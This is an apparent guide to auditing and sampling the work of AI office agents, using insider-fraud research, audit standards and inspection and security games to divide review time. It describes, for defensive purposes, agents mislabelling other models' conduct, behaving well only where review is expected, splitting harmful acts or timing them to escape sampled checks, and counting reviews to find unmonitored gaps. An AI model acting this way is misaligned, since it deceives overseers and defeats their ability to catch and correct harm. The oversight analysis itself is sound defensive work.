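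Colleagues have not been a complete safeguard against insiders. In the 2004 CERT study, someone else knew at least part of the insider's plans or activities in 85% of incidents, but those who knew were mostly accomplices or people who stood to benefit. Co-workers knew in only 22%. An organisation could instruct agents to report each other's unusual actions, but some models in the simulations described earlier deliberately mislabelled other models' behaviour, which is a reason not to depend on such reports.

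Customers and suppliers can still complain, so it makes sense to make complaining easier, and other parts of Olken's experiment suggest how. Inviting more villagers to meetings about the road project reduced the money missing from wages but not from materials, probably because workers had a personal reason to check their pay. Customers will likewise report a missing refund but not an excessive permission. Anonymous comment forms reduced the missing money only when schools distributed them and village officials had no control over who received them. For the same reason, an office should send complaints about its billing agent to a person, without letting that agent sort or summarise them first.

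#### Motives and deterrence

Money motivated 81% of the insiders in the 2004 study, and 23% wanted revenge. There is little reason to expect debts or a missed promotion to influence an agent, so background checks and support for employees in financial trouble have no obvious equivalent for agents. But the people who instruct agents still have these motives, so the evidence on human insiders applies directly to them. An employee who wants to hide a payment may find an agent more obedient than a colleague.

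An agent might also do harm for reasons with no close human parallel, such as a badly chosen training goal. Basing checks on what the agent can change is safer than basing them on a guess about its goals.

Deterrence may not carry over to agents either. Indonesian officials stole less because they expected an audit and feared public embarrassment or losing an election. An agent might ignore the threat of an audit, or behave well only in the tasks where it expects a review. The second response would be displacement, which an organisation could test for with repeated runs. It could give an agent the same invented workload many times, tell it in half of the runs that people will check the memos and in the other half that they will check the transfers, and count the harmful changes in each kind of task. The agent might suspect a test, so a good result would be only weak reassurance, but if the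 harmful changes shifted to whichever task it expected to go unchecked, that would be strong evidence of a problem.

#### Time and absence

How long human frauds last is a poor guide to how quickly an agent could cause a loss. One fraud in the CERT cases involved 132 thefts over at least 32 months, while the office agent can change 412 customer records in one night. It is more useful to count how many tasks an agent can complete before somebody examines one. A monthly audit that would catch a dishonest clerk after a few false invoices might come after thousands of false changes by an agent.

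The discovery in Dixon suggests another check. Once or twice a year, the office could suspend its agent for a week and have a person or a different model do the routine work. The replacement should work from the original records, not the agent's saved notes or summaries, which could repeat the fault. Swanson found the hidden account by getting the statements directly from the bank.

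## Decide how many routine tasks to examine

Replacing an agent for a week is too disruptive to do more than once or twice a year. The rest of the time, an organisation must rely on checking a sample of the agent's finished work. For routine tasks, the sample will be a tiny fraction of the total, so it helps to work out in advance what checking it can reveal.

### Start from a complete list

Reviewers usually draw their sample from the log of agents' actions, so they can't select an action that is missing from the log, however large the sample. If agents do 8,100 tasks in a week but the log lists only 8,000, reviewers could read all 8,000 and still learn nothing about the other 100. The missing tasks may well include the worst ones, since a crash or a deliberate deletion can leave a gap in the log.

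Security features don't solve this, because they protect only the entries that somebody wrote, as Zhao (2026) argues in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. Many logs have digital signatures and a hash chain, in which each entry contains a short fingerprint of the one before, so that a later edit breaks the chain. In Zhao's invented example, an agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails with attachments to outsiders, but the company's mail gateway, which handles all outgoing email, recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that the log doesn't cover, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the agent's account. Zhao also cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues in which a hash chain over an agent system's own log flagged none of 28 planted omissions and false entries, while a log kept outside the system flagged all of them.

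The remedy is to compare the agent's log with a record that the agent doesn't write, such as a database's own change history or a bank statement. The comparison should run in both directions, because starting from the database reveals changes the agent didn't log, while starting from the log reveals actions it reported but never carried out. The FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 330 (Revised July 2017)* (2022) similarly suggests that auditors test for omissions by choosing items that ought to be in the accounts and checking whether they are there. For the nightly customer sync, an administrator could pick 20 changed rows from the billing database's history and find the logged run that changed each one. The comparison will miss actions that appear in neither record, so it also makes sense to limit the systems an agent can connect to.

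Reviewers can also create gaps in the list by removing incomplete runs. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) includes this among the normal steps for preparing logs, though it says that the choice depends on the purpose of the analysis. Removing incomplete runs is reasonable when measuring what an AI system can do. It would be a mistake in oversight, because a sync that stopped halfway may have overwritten half of the customer table.

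### The chance of finding a fault

Let p be the share of tasks that are faulty, and c the catch rate, the chance that a reviewer notices a fault in a task they examine. If a reviewer picks one task at random, the chance of finding a fault is c × p, and the chance of finding nothing is 1 − cp. The chance of finding nothing in n tasks is (1 − cp)ⁿ, provided that the results are independent. The chance of finding at least one fault is therefore:

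1 − (1 − cp)ⁿ

At an invented company, larger than the office in the earlier examples, agents do 200 judgment-heavy tasks and 8,000 routine tasks each week. Staff have time to review only 200 of these, so reading all the judgment-heavy work would leave no time for routine tasks. Suppose that they instead use 40 of the reviews for randomly chosen routine tasks, and that 0.1% of routine tasks, or eight a week, are faulty.

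| Chance of finding at least one fault | One week (40 tasks) | Three months (520 tasks) | One year (2,080 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers notice every fault they examine | 3.9% | 40.6% | 87.5% |
| Reviewers notice half | 2.0% | 22.9% | 64.7% |
| Reviewers notice 2.4% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 4.9% |

The top row is also the chance of selecting a faulty task, whether or not anyone notices the fault. The bottom row can be realistic, because a reviewer who checks only ten rows in a sync of 412 has a 2.4% chance of seeing a single wrong bank account. In that case, it would be much better to check fewer syncs thoroughly or to sample individual changed rows instead of runs.

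The sample should cover the whole week. If reviewers take the first 40 tasks on Monday morning, they can't find a fault that occurs only in Friday night's transfers, and the formula doesn't apply.

### Faults that persist and acts that happen once

Reviewers have a 64.7% chance of finding at least one fault in a year, but they will miss nearly all of the faults. Agents in this company produce about 416 faulty routine tasks a year. The sample will include about two of them, and reviewers who notice half of the faults they examine will notice about one.

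Finding one fault is still valuable if its cause keeps producing others. Suppose an agent misreads a date format and misdates eight records each week. Once a reviewer notices one wrong date, staff can search the log for the same pattern, correct the other records and fix the cause. Under the FRC standard, auditors should similarly not assume that an error or fraud is isolated. But if the 416 faults all have unrelated causes, finding one achieves very little.

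Even a persistent fault can go undetected for months. If reviewers notice every fault in the tasks they examine, it takes 18 weeks before they are more likely than not to have found it, or 35 weeks if they notice only half. The damage done in the meantime depends on the task, and the earlier calculations of reach can help to estimate it.

Sampling works very badly for a single irreversible act. Suppose an agent deletes the customer table and its backups in one of the 8,000 tasks. That task has a 0.5% chance of being among the 40 reviewed, and with a catch rate of 50%, the chance of finding the deletion is 0.25%. Waiting doesn't help, because next week's sample comes from next week's tasks. Spending all 200 reviews on routine work would raise the chance of selecting the task to only 2.5%. Even if a reviewer found the deletion, the data would already be gone. For acts like this, the company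 needs to require approval beforehand or remove the agent's permission.

The yearly figures also assume that the agent stays the same all year. Under the FRC standard, auditors can rely on old evidence that a company's safeguard works only if the safeguard hasn't changed in a way that matters. Even then, they must test it at least once in every three audits, and every year if it covers a significant risk. An organisation can apply the same idea to its agents. If it switches to a new model every three months, clean samples from the old model provide little evidence about the new one, so the three-month column is more relevant than the yearly one.

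### Small numbers of tasks

The formula works as if the reviewer could pick the same task twice. This makes almost no difference with 40 tasks out of 8,000, but it matters when the sample is a large part of the total. Suppose one of the 20 customer syncs in the earlier office's month is faulty and a reviewer examines ten of them. The chance of selecting the faulty one is 50%, but the formula gives 40%. If the reviewer examines all 20, the chance is 100%, but the formula gives 64%.

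With N tasks, of which F are faulty, the exact chance that a sample of n contains no faulty task is:

(N − F)/N × (N − F − 1)/(N − 1) × … (n factors in all)

Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of selecting at least one faulty task. For two faulty syncs out of 20 and a sample of ten, the exact answer is 76% and the simpler formula gives 65%. Reviewers may also overlook faults in the tasks they examine. The chance of selecting exactly k faulty tasks and missing all of them is the chance of selecting k multiplied by (1 − c)ᵏ. Adding these products for every possible k, including zero, gives the chance of finding no faults.

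The exact version is worth using when reviewers examine more than about a tenth of the tasks. The simpler formula underestimates the chance of detection, so using it instead would lead to somewhat too much checking.

### What a clean sample rules out

If reviewers find no faults in n randomly chosen tasks, the organisation can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It follows from the formula above, because a fault rate of p produces a clean sample with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is small, this probability is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, which falls to 5% when np is about 3. If reviewers notice only a share c of faults, the limit becomes 3/(cn).

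If the company examines 40 tasks in a week and finds no faults, it therefore knows only that the fault rate is probably below 7.5%, which would still allow 600 faulty tasks a week. A year of such weeks lowers the limit to 0.14%, or about 12 faulty tasks a week. If the checks catch only half of the faults, the limit is 23 a week. So even after a year without finding a fault, the company couldn't rule out the eight faults a week that the example assumes.

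A clean sample also doesn't show that the safeguards work, because there may have been no errors for them to stop. Under the FRC standard, auditors who find no errors in a company's accounts can't treat that as evidence that its controls are effective.

### How many checks rare faults need

Bodkin and colleagues similarly calculated how many of their comprehension audits it takes to find at least one failure. In these audits, independent auditors ask researchers to explain, without help from AI, work they are responsible for. The first three rows below come from Bodkin and colleagues, and the last two apply the same formula to the faults in the running example.

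| Failure rate | Checks for a 50% chance | Checks for a 90% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 | 4,603 |
| 0.1%, with half of faults noticed | 1,386 | 4,605 | 9,209 |

Bodkin and colleagues assume random selection and independent failures, and they don't include a separate catch rate. On those assumptions, 17 audits a quarter are enough to uncover a very common problem. They note that at lower failure rates, auditors need to rely on signs of risk to find problems early.

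Signs of risk matter even more for routine work, where faults are likely to be much rarer. At 40 a week, completing 4,605 checks would take more than two years. A company could add reviewers, but it would usually do better to direct some existing checks towards tasks where faults are more likely or more harmful.

### Sampling some kinds of task more heavily

In stratified sampling, reviewers divide the tasks into groups, called strata, and draw a separate random sample from each. Suppose the 8,000 routine tasks consist of 6,000 calendar changes, 1,900 record updates and 100 access requests. A simple random sample of 40 has about a 60% chance of including no access requests. If one access request is faulty, reserving ten of the 40 places for access requests raises the chance of selecting it from 0.5% to 10%, but leaves only 30 places for the other tasks.

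Dubois and colleagues recommend the same approach for categories that are rare but important. Their example is conversations about mental health crises, which might make up only 5% of a chatbot's traffic.

Anyone who estimates the overall fault rate from such a sample has to correct for the heavier sampling. Suppose reviewers find one fault among ten access requests and none among 30 other tasks. This suggests that about ten of the week's 100 access requests are faulty, so the better estimate of the overall fault rate is 10 out of 8,000 tasks, or 0.125%. Dividing one fault by the 40 tasks reviewed would instead give 2.5%, or 200 faulty tasks a week. Both estimates are very uncertain because they rest on a single fault.

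#### Neyman allocation

Reviewers still need to decide how many tasks to sample from each stratum. The statistician Jerzy Neyman showed in 1934 that an estimate of an overall total or average is most precise when each stratum's share of the sample is proportional to N × S. Here N is the number of tasks in the stratum, and S is their standard deviation, which measures how much they differ from one another. When each task is either faulty or sound, S is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the fraction of the stratum's tasks that are faulty.

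Suppose the eight faulty tasks consist of three calendar changes, four record updates and one access request. For access requests, p is 1%, so S is about 0.0995 and N × S is 9.9. The figures for calendar changes and record updates are 134.1 and 87.1, which makes the total 231.2. Access requests therefore get 40 × 9.9/231.2, or about two places.

That is still very few for tasks that could destroy the customer table, because this version treats every fault as equally important. The company can instead estimate the total damage by multiplying each S by the damage a fault could do. The table uses the highest reach figures from the earlier office example.

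| | Calendar changes | Record updates | Access requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks a week | 6,000 | 1,900 | 100 |
| Assumed faulty tasks | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Damage per fault | $350 | $27,000 | $210,000 |
| Average places in a simple random sample | 30 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Neyman allocation, counting faults | 23 | 15 | 2 |
| Neyman allocation, counting damage | 0 | 21 | 19 |

Counting damage gives a much more sensible number of access requests, although it exaggerates the harm, since few faults would do the worst damage possible. But it leaves no places in the sample for calendar changes, and the calculation depends on guesses about how often each kind of task goes wrong. If the company believes that a kind of task never fails, S is zero, so reviewers would examine none of those tasks and could never discover that the company was wrong.

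### Sampling by value

Auditors often use monetary-unit sampling, which makes larger transactions more likely to be selected. The auditor samples individual dollars, then examines the transaction each sampled dollar belongs to.

Suppose agents record 500 refunds worth $75,000 in a week, and a reviewer wants to examine 15. Dividing $75,000 by 15 gives an interval of $5,000. The reviewer picks a random starting point within the first $5,000, say the 1,700th dollar, then takes every 5,000th dollar from there. If the first refund on the list is $900 and the next is $1,200, the 1,700th dollar falls in the $1,200 refund, so the reviewer examines that one. A refund of $150 has a 3% chance of selection, one of $4,000 has an 80% chance, and any refund of $5,000 or more is certain to be selected. If none of the 15 is overstated, the reviewer can use the rule of three to conclude with 95% confidence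 that the total overstatement is below about 3 × $5,000, or $15,000.

Monetary-unit sampling is efficient when the main worry is that some recorded amounts are too high. A simple random sample of 15 would have only a 3% chance of including the $4,000 refund. If a dishonest employee has an agent split a false $4,000 refund into 100 refunds of $40, scattered through the list, monetary-unit sampling still has about a 55% chance of selecting at least one. A simple random sample has about a 97% chance, because every refund is equally likely to be selected, whatever its size.

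The method's main weakness is that it relies on the recorded amounts. If an agent pays out $4,000 but records $40, the payment's chance of selection falls from 80% to 0.8%. If the agent doesn't record the payment at all, the chance is zero. In the first case, the bank statement would show refunds of $78,960 against $75,000 in the log, so comparing the totals could reveal a problem that the sample would almost certainly miss.

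An organisation that samples tasks in proportion to their estimated reach would have the same weakness. A token renewal that someone has labelled "minor admin" would hardly ever come up for review, however much access the token grants. Wide reach is a good reason to examine a task more often, but a low estimate alone shouldn't exempt a task from review.

### What auditors must test whatever the risk

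Auditors also choose most of their tests based on how risky they think each part of the accounts is, so they could neglect parts they have wrongly judged safe. Their professional standards deal with this by making some tests compulsory. Many countries adopt the international standards written by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), with small changes.

#### Every material class

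International Standard on Auditing 330 (ISA 330) requires auditors to gather stronger evidence where they see more risk. They must also carry out "substantive procedures" on every material class of transactions, account balance and disclosure, however low they judge the risk. Auditors use these procedures to look for errors in the figures themselves, for example by comparing recorded sales with invoices. An item is material if an error in it could influence people who rely on the accounts. An auditor who thinks a company's payroll is very safe must therefore still test some of it, though not every aspect.

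The FRC edition gives two reasons. Assessing risk takes judgment, so auditors may miss some risks. Controls also have built-in limits, and managers can override them.

The requirement may not last, because the IAASB proposed removing it in August 2026. The AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a consultation paper from Australia's standard setter, says the aim is to reinforce the more rigorous risk assessment that another standard, ISA 315, now requires. Auditors would instead have to step back and evaluate whether their evidence is sufficient, and document more of their reasoning. In *Audit evidence & Risk response* (2026), New Zealand's standard setter, the XRB, expects extra paperwork where auditors leave a material item untested because they have found no risk in it.

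In April, before the proposal came out, the Public Interest Oversight Board (PIOB), which supervises the IAASB, noted that the IAASB had spent a lot of time debating whether to remove, keep or modify the rule. PIOB (2026) encouraged the IAASB to consider the views of regulators, among others. The IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) are open for comment until 15 December 2026, and its *Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) sets a target of late 2027 for the final text. The IAASB suggests that the new standards take effect at least 18 months after approval, so the present rule is likely to apply until about the middle of 2029 even if the proposal succeeds.

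#### Journal entries and surprise

The standard on fraud, ISA 240, is moving in the opposite direction. IAASB (2025) announced a stronger version in July 2025, which applies to accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025) reproduces the text. Auditors must test journal entries, the kind of bookkeeping change that hid WorldCom's fraud, no matter how low they think the risk is that managers will override controls. They must obtain evidence that the list of entries is complete, select some entries from the end of the period, and decide whether to test others from the rest of the period.

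Auditors must also make some of their tests unpredictable in type, timing or extent, because people can evade tests they can predict. The insider mentioned earlier did this by avoiding the ends of months and quarters.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates audits of listed companies in the United States, also requires auditors to test journal entries and include some unpredictability in their testing. Its rule about testing each part of the accounts is narrower than the one in the current ISA 330, because it covers only accounts with a reasonable possibility of a material error. The IAASB now proposes a fairly similar rule.

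### A similar rule for agents

The reasons behind these requirements apply to AI agents at least as strongly. Reach ratings are guesses, and an employee who gives an agent its instructions may be able to get around the controls on it. An organisation could adopt a rule along these lines:

1. Before drawing a sample, reviewers compare the log with a record that the agent doesn't write, and investigate any differences.
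2. Every month, they examine some randomly chosen tasks of every kind that could do serious harm in total, however safe that kind seems.
3. They always include some changes to permissions and some direct edits to important records.
4. They vary the timing, size and method of their checks, and don't tell the agent or the people who instruct it what to expect.

The limit for serious harm should apply to all tasks of one kind taken together, as it does in auditing. One wrong meeting time costs at most $350 in the example, but agents make 6,000 calendar changes a week, and a fault affecting a tenth of them could be very expensive. Permission changes and direct edits are the closest equivalents of journal entries, because other people's work depends on them but hardly anyone reads them.

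The IAASB may be right that auditors can now rely more on their assessment of risk, but it would be a bad idea for organisations that run agents to do the same yet. Auditors have had decades to learn where company accounts go wrong, whereas most reach ratings will be new, and a change of model or permissions can immediately make them out of date.

If the company has 12 kinds of routine task, two compulsory checks of each kind every week would take up 24 of its 40 routine reviews and leave 16 for the greatest risks. Each kind would get 104 checks a year. According to the table from Bodkin and colleagues, 90 checks are enough for a 99% chance of finding a problem that affects 5% of tasks, if reviewers notice every fault in the tasks they examine. They would probably miss a problem that affects one task in a thousand. The compulsory checks are therefore mainly a way to find kinds of task that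 go wrong much more often than anyone thought.

Reviewers would also need to carry out the compulsory checks even when they look pointless. Bodkin and colleagues let auditors cancel most planned audits if they write down a good reason, such as low risk, but not those a policy requires them to choose at random or for coverage. Without a similar restriction, busy reviewers would probably skip the dullest tasks first, which are the ones the rule is meant to cover.

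## Divide review time between kinds of task

The compulsory checks set a minimum for each kind of task, but the company still has to divide the rest of its review time. Turan (2026) argues in *Oversight Has a Capacity* that choosing which agent actions should wait for a person is partly a resource allocation problem, because every interruption uses some of that person's attention. The best division depends on whether faults happen by accident, which is the simpler case, or somebody chooses where they happen.

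### Harm prevented per minute

For accidental failures, reviewers should start with the tasks where a minute of review prevents the most harm:

harm prevented per minute = fault rate × harm × catch rate ÷ review time

Harm here means the average damage that a review could still prevent. It is usually lower than a task's reach, which is the worst case, and it is close to zero if the review comes after something irreversible has happened. In the examples below, one unit of harm is $1,000.

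| | Fault rate | Harm | Catch rate | Review time | Harm prevented per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment-heavy tasks | 2% | 100 | 0.5 | 30 minutes | 0.033 |
| High-reach routine tasks | 0.1% | 100 | 0.9 | 2 minutes | 0.045 |
| Ordinary routine tasks | 0.1% | 10 | 0.9 | 1 minute | 0.009 |

High-reach routine tasks rank first for review time, even though they go wrong a twentieth as often as judgment-heavy ones, because checking them is quick and usually reveals any fault.

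If accidents were the only concern, however, following this order would prevent only slightly more harm than reading only the judgment-heavy work. Suppose the company from the sampling examples has 6,000 minutes of review time a week, exactly enough to read all 200 judgment-heavy tasks, and that 100 of its 8,000 routine tasks have high reach. Reading only the judgment-heavy work prevents 200 units of harm a week. Checking the 100 high-reach tasks first takes 200 minutes and leaves time to read about 193 judgment-heavy tasks. Together, these reviews prevent about 202 units.

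The order at the top is also fragile. Any one of these changes would put high-reach routine tasks below judgment-heavy ones:

| Input for high-reach routine tasks | Assumed value | Order reverses if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Fault rate | 0.1% | below 0.074% |
| Harm | 100 | below 74 |
| Catch rate | 0.9 | below 0.67 |
| Review time | 2 minutes | above 2.7 minutes |

Telling a fault rate of 0.1% from one of 0.074% would take tens of thousands of checks, so the company should treat the two kinds of task as tied. Ordinary routine tasks rank much lower. To match judgment-heavy work, they would need a fault rate of 0.37% or a check that takes 16 seconds.

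Review time is the easiest of these inputs to measure, and it can matter a lot. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates ways of correcting payment errors in the main US food-assistance programme. It compares ordinary review of risky categories with a combined approach that also has people check errors flagged by AI. Ordinary review alone cost a median of 8.0 times as much as the combined approach when each flag took 2.5 minutes to check, and 4.2 times as much when each flag took ten minutes.

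#### When to skip a check

A check is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than the reviewer could prevent by doing something else. *Queue & AI* (2026) models this as a queue, in which every extra minute spent on one AI output delays all the tasks waiting behind it. The busier reviewers are, the more delay each further minute of review adds. The best policy in the model is to check an output only if its risk of error seems to exceed a threshold, which rises as the queue gets longer.

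In the running example, a minute spent reviewing judgment-heavy work prevents 0.033 units, so reviewers should skip ordinary routine tasks unless the fault rate exceeds 0.37%. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a study of how to measure the time that AI saves, recommends backing any decision to skip review with about 3/q clean audits (the rule of three again), where q is the highest acceptable error rate. With q at 0.37%, reviewers need about 810 clean audits, or 900 if they notice only 90% of faults. At 40 audits a week, 900 would take more than five months.

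*Counting the Bandages* also shows that both too little and too much checking can waste time. When an AI reviewer overrated the model whose drafts it was checking, it saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but let through errors that took up 135 minutes later. In another test, a reviewer with no information about the drafting model checked every line of 20 drafts, which more than doubled the time the work took, and corrected nothing. These results come from a single reviewer model whose prompt stated how much time checking and errors would take, so the exact figures won't apply to an office.

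### When someone chooses where to act

The formula gives less attention to tasks that have rarely gone wrong, which gives anyone who wants to do harm a reason to choose those tasks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends relaxing approval requirements for agents that prove reliable. This makes sense for accidents, but an agent's good record under review is weak evidence of what it would do where it expects no review. People respond to such gaps, as the importers and companies in the displacement studies did. Researchers who study how to supervise AI models that may not cooperate have a similar worry, that a model could wait until it is least likely to be caught.

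Economists and mathematicians have studied this problem since the Cold War using inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether an inspectee follows rules that they have a reason to break. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) lists arms control, tax audits and fare evasion among their applications.

Suppose an employee can have the office agent approve a false invoice. The employee gains $1,000 if nobody checks it, but loses $9,000 in pay and penalties if somebody does. A check costs the company $10 and prevents its loss from a false invoice. If the company never checks, the employee will cheat every time. If it always checks, the employee won't cheat, so the company will have a reason to stop checking. The only stable outcome is for both to choose at random, which game theorists call a mixed equilibrium.

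Each side's probability has to leave the other indifferent between its two options. If the company checks a share q of invoices, cheating gains the employee nothing on average when 1,000 × (1 − q) = 9,000 × q, so q is 10%. If the employee cheats on a share v of invoices, an unchecked invoice costs the company $1,000 × v on average. This equals the $10 cost of a check when v is 1%. The company then loses $10 per invoice on average, whether it checks or not.

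The company can do much better by committing to a rate of checks in advance. If it credibly announces that it will check slightly more than 10% of invoices, an employee who acts purely on expected gain will stop cheating, and the company's cost will fall to about $1 per invoice. The mathematician Michael Maschler introduced this idea, which game theorists call inspector leadership. The commitment requires the company to keep checking even after months without a false invoice.

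In an early inspection game by Melvin Dresher, an inspector spreads a few inspections over a larger number of periods, and the inspectee can count them. Once the inspector has used them all, the inspectee can cheat safely in the remaining periods. If a company has a fixed number of reviews each week, an agent that could see how many had taken place would have the same advantage, which is another reason to hide the review records from it.

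Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, extend this approach to several kinds of claim, such as applications for different levels of benefit. They use "agents" to mean people who might lie, not AI systems. In their model, someone who makes a false claim gains its value minus the penalty times the chance of an audit. An inspector who wants every kind of lie to be worth the same amount u must therefore audit each kind with probability:

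(value of the claim − u) ÷ penalty

If the penalty is $2,000, a false $500 claim must have a 25% chance of being audited for the liar to gain nothing on average, and a false $100 claim must have a 5% chance. Das and colleagues find that changing the audit rates after seeing the claims gives no advantage over fixing them in advance. But they assume a very large number of claimants, none of whom can affect the totals alone. Thousands of copies of one AI model might all change their behaviour together, so this result may not hold for them.

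The invoice example depends on the employee fearing a penalty. As noted in the comparison with human insiders, an AI agent might not care about any penalty the company can impose. In that case, checks reduce harm only when they catch the act, and the company needs a plan that limits the damage without relying on deterrence.

### Equalise the expected loss

Security games offer such a plan. A defender has too few guards for all the targets and chooses the probability of guarding each one. An attacker learns these probabilities, but not where the guards will be on a given day, and attacks the most attractive target. Economists call these Stackelberg games, because one player commits first and the other responds. *Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018) reports that Los Angeles International Airport has used them since 2007 to randomise road checkpoints, and the US Federal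 Air Marshal Service since 2009 to assign armed marshals to flights. This shows that such schedules are practical, but attacks on airports and aircraft are too rare to show how well the schedules work.

Sinha and colleagues give an example with two guards and four targets:

| Target | Attacker's payoff if unguarded | Attacker's payoff if guarded | Best share of time to guard it |
|---|---|---|---|
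| 1 | 1 | −1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2 | −4 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 4 | −4 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 10 | −5 | 2/3 |

With these shares, the attacker's expected payoff is zero at every target. At target 4, for instance, it is 1/3 × 10 − 2/3 × 5 = 0. Target 1 needs more guarding than target 2, even though it is worth less to the attacker, because the attacker loses so little by failing there.

An attacker who faced these odds would do no better by attacking than by doing nothing. *Audit Games* (2013) adds the option of doing nothing to the model as a dummy target with no gains or losses, and also lets the defender choose the level of punishment. In the example, slightly more guarding or slightly harsher punishment would make doing nothing the attacker's best choice.

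*Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes a quick way to find the shares. The defender adds protection to the target the attacker finds most attractive until it is no more attractive than the next one, then adds protection to both until they are no more attractive than the third, and so on. The process stops when the guards run out or one target has full protection. Targets that are still less attractive than these get no guards, because guarding them wouldn't change what the attacker does.

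#### The rule for reviews

For the company's reviews, assume for now that every review takes the same time and catches every fault, and that the opponent wants to do as much harm as possible in a single act. If reviewers examine a share x of the tasks of some kind, and one bad act of that kind does harm h, the expected loss from it is:

L = h × (1 − x)

Suppose this loss is higher for contract memos than for syncs. Moving some reviews from syncs to memos then lowers the worst loss, and it keeps doing so until the two are equal. In the best plan, every kind of task that gets any reviews therefore has the same expected loss L. Rearranging the formula gives the coverage for each:

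x = 1 − L/h

A kind of task whose harm is below L gets no reviews, because an attack on it would do less damage than an attack elsewhere.

The company has 200 judgment-heavy tasks with a harm of 100 each, 8,000 routine tasks with a harm of 10 each, and 200 reviews. L must use up exactly those reviews:

200 × (1 − L/100) + 8,000 × (1 − L/10) = 200

This gives an L of about 9.98. Reviewers should examine about 90% of the judgment-heavy tasks (180 a week) and 0.25% of the routine ones (20 a week). Examining all 200 judgment-heavy tasks would leave a worst loss of 10, which is practically the same. Spreading the reviews evenly over all 8,200 tasks would leave a worst loss of almost 98. If the assumed harms are right, supervisors who concentrate on judgment-heavy work are making the right choice even against a calculating opponent.

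#### One wrong rating

Suppose that 100 of the routine tasks are token renewals that someone has rated as minor, but each could actually cause a harm of 100. The plan still covers only 0.25% of them, so the worst loss is 100 × 0.9975, or 99.75. The opponent may well know about the mistake, since an agent holding a token can often find out what it permits.

If the company corrects the ratings, it has 300 tasks with a harm of 100. It should spread its 200 reviews evenly over them, covering two thirds of each kind, which lowers the worst loss to 33.3. Ordinary routine tasks get no reviews, because their harm of 10 is already below 33.3. Coverage of judgment-heavy work drops from 90% to 67%, so fewer memos would get a careful reading, but a danger that managers had not noticed would be greatly reduced. To bring the worst loss back to about 10, the company would need 270 reviews a week.

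The corrected plan could fail in the same way if another rating is wrong, so the company still needs its compulsory checks, in which people review a randomly chosen minimum share of every kind of task. Reserving 20 reviews for the other 7,900 routine tasks would raise the worst loss from 33.3 to 40.

### Many small acts

The calculation assumes that the opponent acts once. An employee who has the agent pay false refunds, or an agent that alters records, could do it 50 times. With 0.25% coverage, the chance that reviewers examine any of the 50 is:

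1 − 0.9975⁵⁰ ≈ 12%

The plan listed each of these acts as a minor risk, but if each causes 10 units of harm, the total is 500, five times the harm of the worst judgment-heavy fault.

The company should therefore rate related acts together. Tasks might belong together if they pay the same person, change the same table or follow from the same instruction. Suppose the 8,000 routine tasks form 160 groups of 50, and each group could hide a harm of 500. Suppose also that a reviewer can check a whole group in the time one ordinary review takes, for example by comparing total refunds to each bank account with the complaints that justified them. Under the equalising rule, reviewers would then examine 86% of the groups and 31% of the judgment-heavy tasks, and the worst loss would be 69.

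This almost reverses the earlier plan, but it depends on a quick check that works for the whole group and on guessing how an opponent would spread the acts. Someone who knew that reviewers add up refunds by bank account could spread the refunds across 50 accounts, so it is better to group the same tasks in several ways and vary which grouping reviewers use.

Two actions can also do more harm together than the sum of the harm each does alone. Changing one supplier's bank details might do little damage, and so might switching off the email that confirms such changes, but together they could let a thief collect a large payment. *Security Game with Non-additive Utilities and Multiple Attacker Resources* (2017) deals with attackers who can strike several targets whose combined value differs from the sum of their individual values.

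Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, found another problem with repeated acts. If the attacker can strike only one target, a plan that is best against an attacker who has watched the guards is usually also a good response to one who hasn't, so the defender doesn't need to know which kind it faces. This often stops being true when the attacker can strike several targets at once. It would then matter to the company whether an agent can work out the review rates, which is hard to establish.

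### Unknown harms and careless opponents

The harm figures in these examples are guesses, and changing them can change the best plan considerably. If a routine fault does a harm of 20 instead of 10, the company should review 160 judgment-heavy tasks and 40 routine ones. The sampling examples used the same split, so 40 routine reviews may be too many or too few, depending on the harm of a routine fault, which nobody knows precisely. A cautious company could calculate the plan with both the low and high ends of its estimates and see which kinds of task swap priority.

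*Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) uses game theory to decide the order in which auditors should investigate alerts about possible database misuse. In its experiments, this worked better than simpler ways of ordering the alerts, but here too it is unclear, as the paper notes, how much the result depends on the chosen parameters.

Reviewers also can't replace one another as easily as the calculation assumes. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) allows for auditors who lack the expertise or authority to examine certain targets. In the office, the lawyer can judge a liability clause but perhaps not a list of database permissions. If only one administrator can read these lists, the company may need to train a second person before it can follow its plan.

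A real opponent may not be as calculating as the one in the model. Sinha and colleagues describe models in which attackers choose attractive and poorly guarded targets more often, but not always. A misbehaving agent may just take whatever opportunity its current task gives it. Against such an opponent, a task's frequency matters as well as its harm, and the best plan is somewhere between the equalising rule and the rule for accidents. The equalising rule is still useful because it limits the expected loss from any single act, whatever the opponent does, if the estimates of harm and catch rates are right.

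### How reviews can make unreviewed work worse

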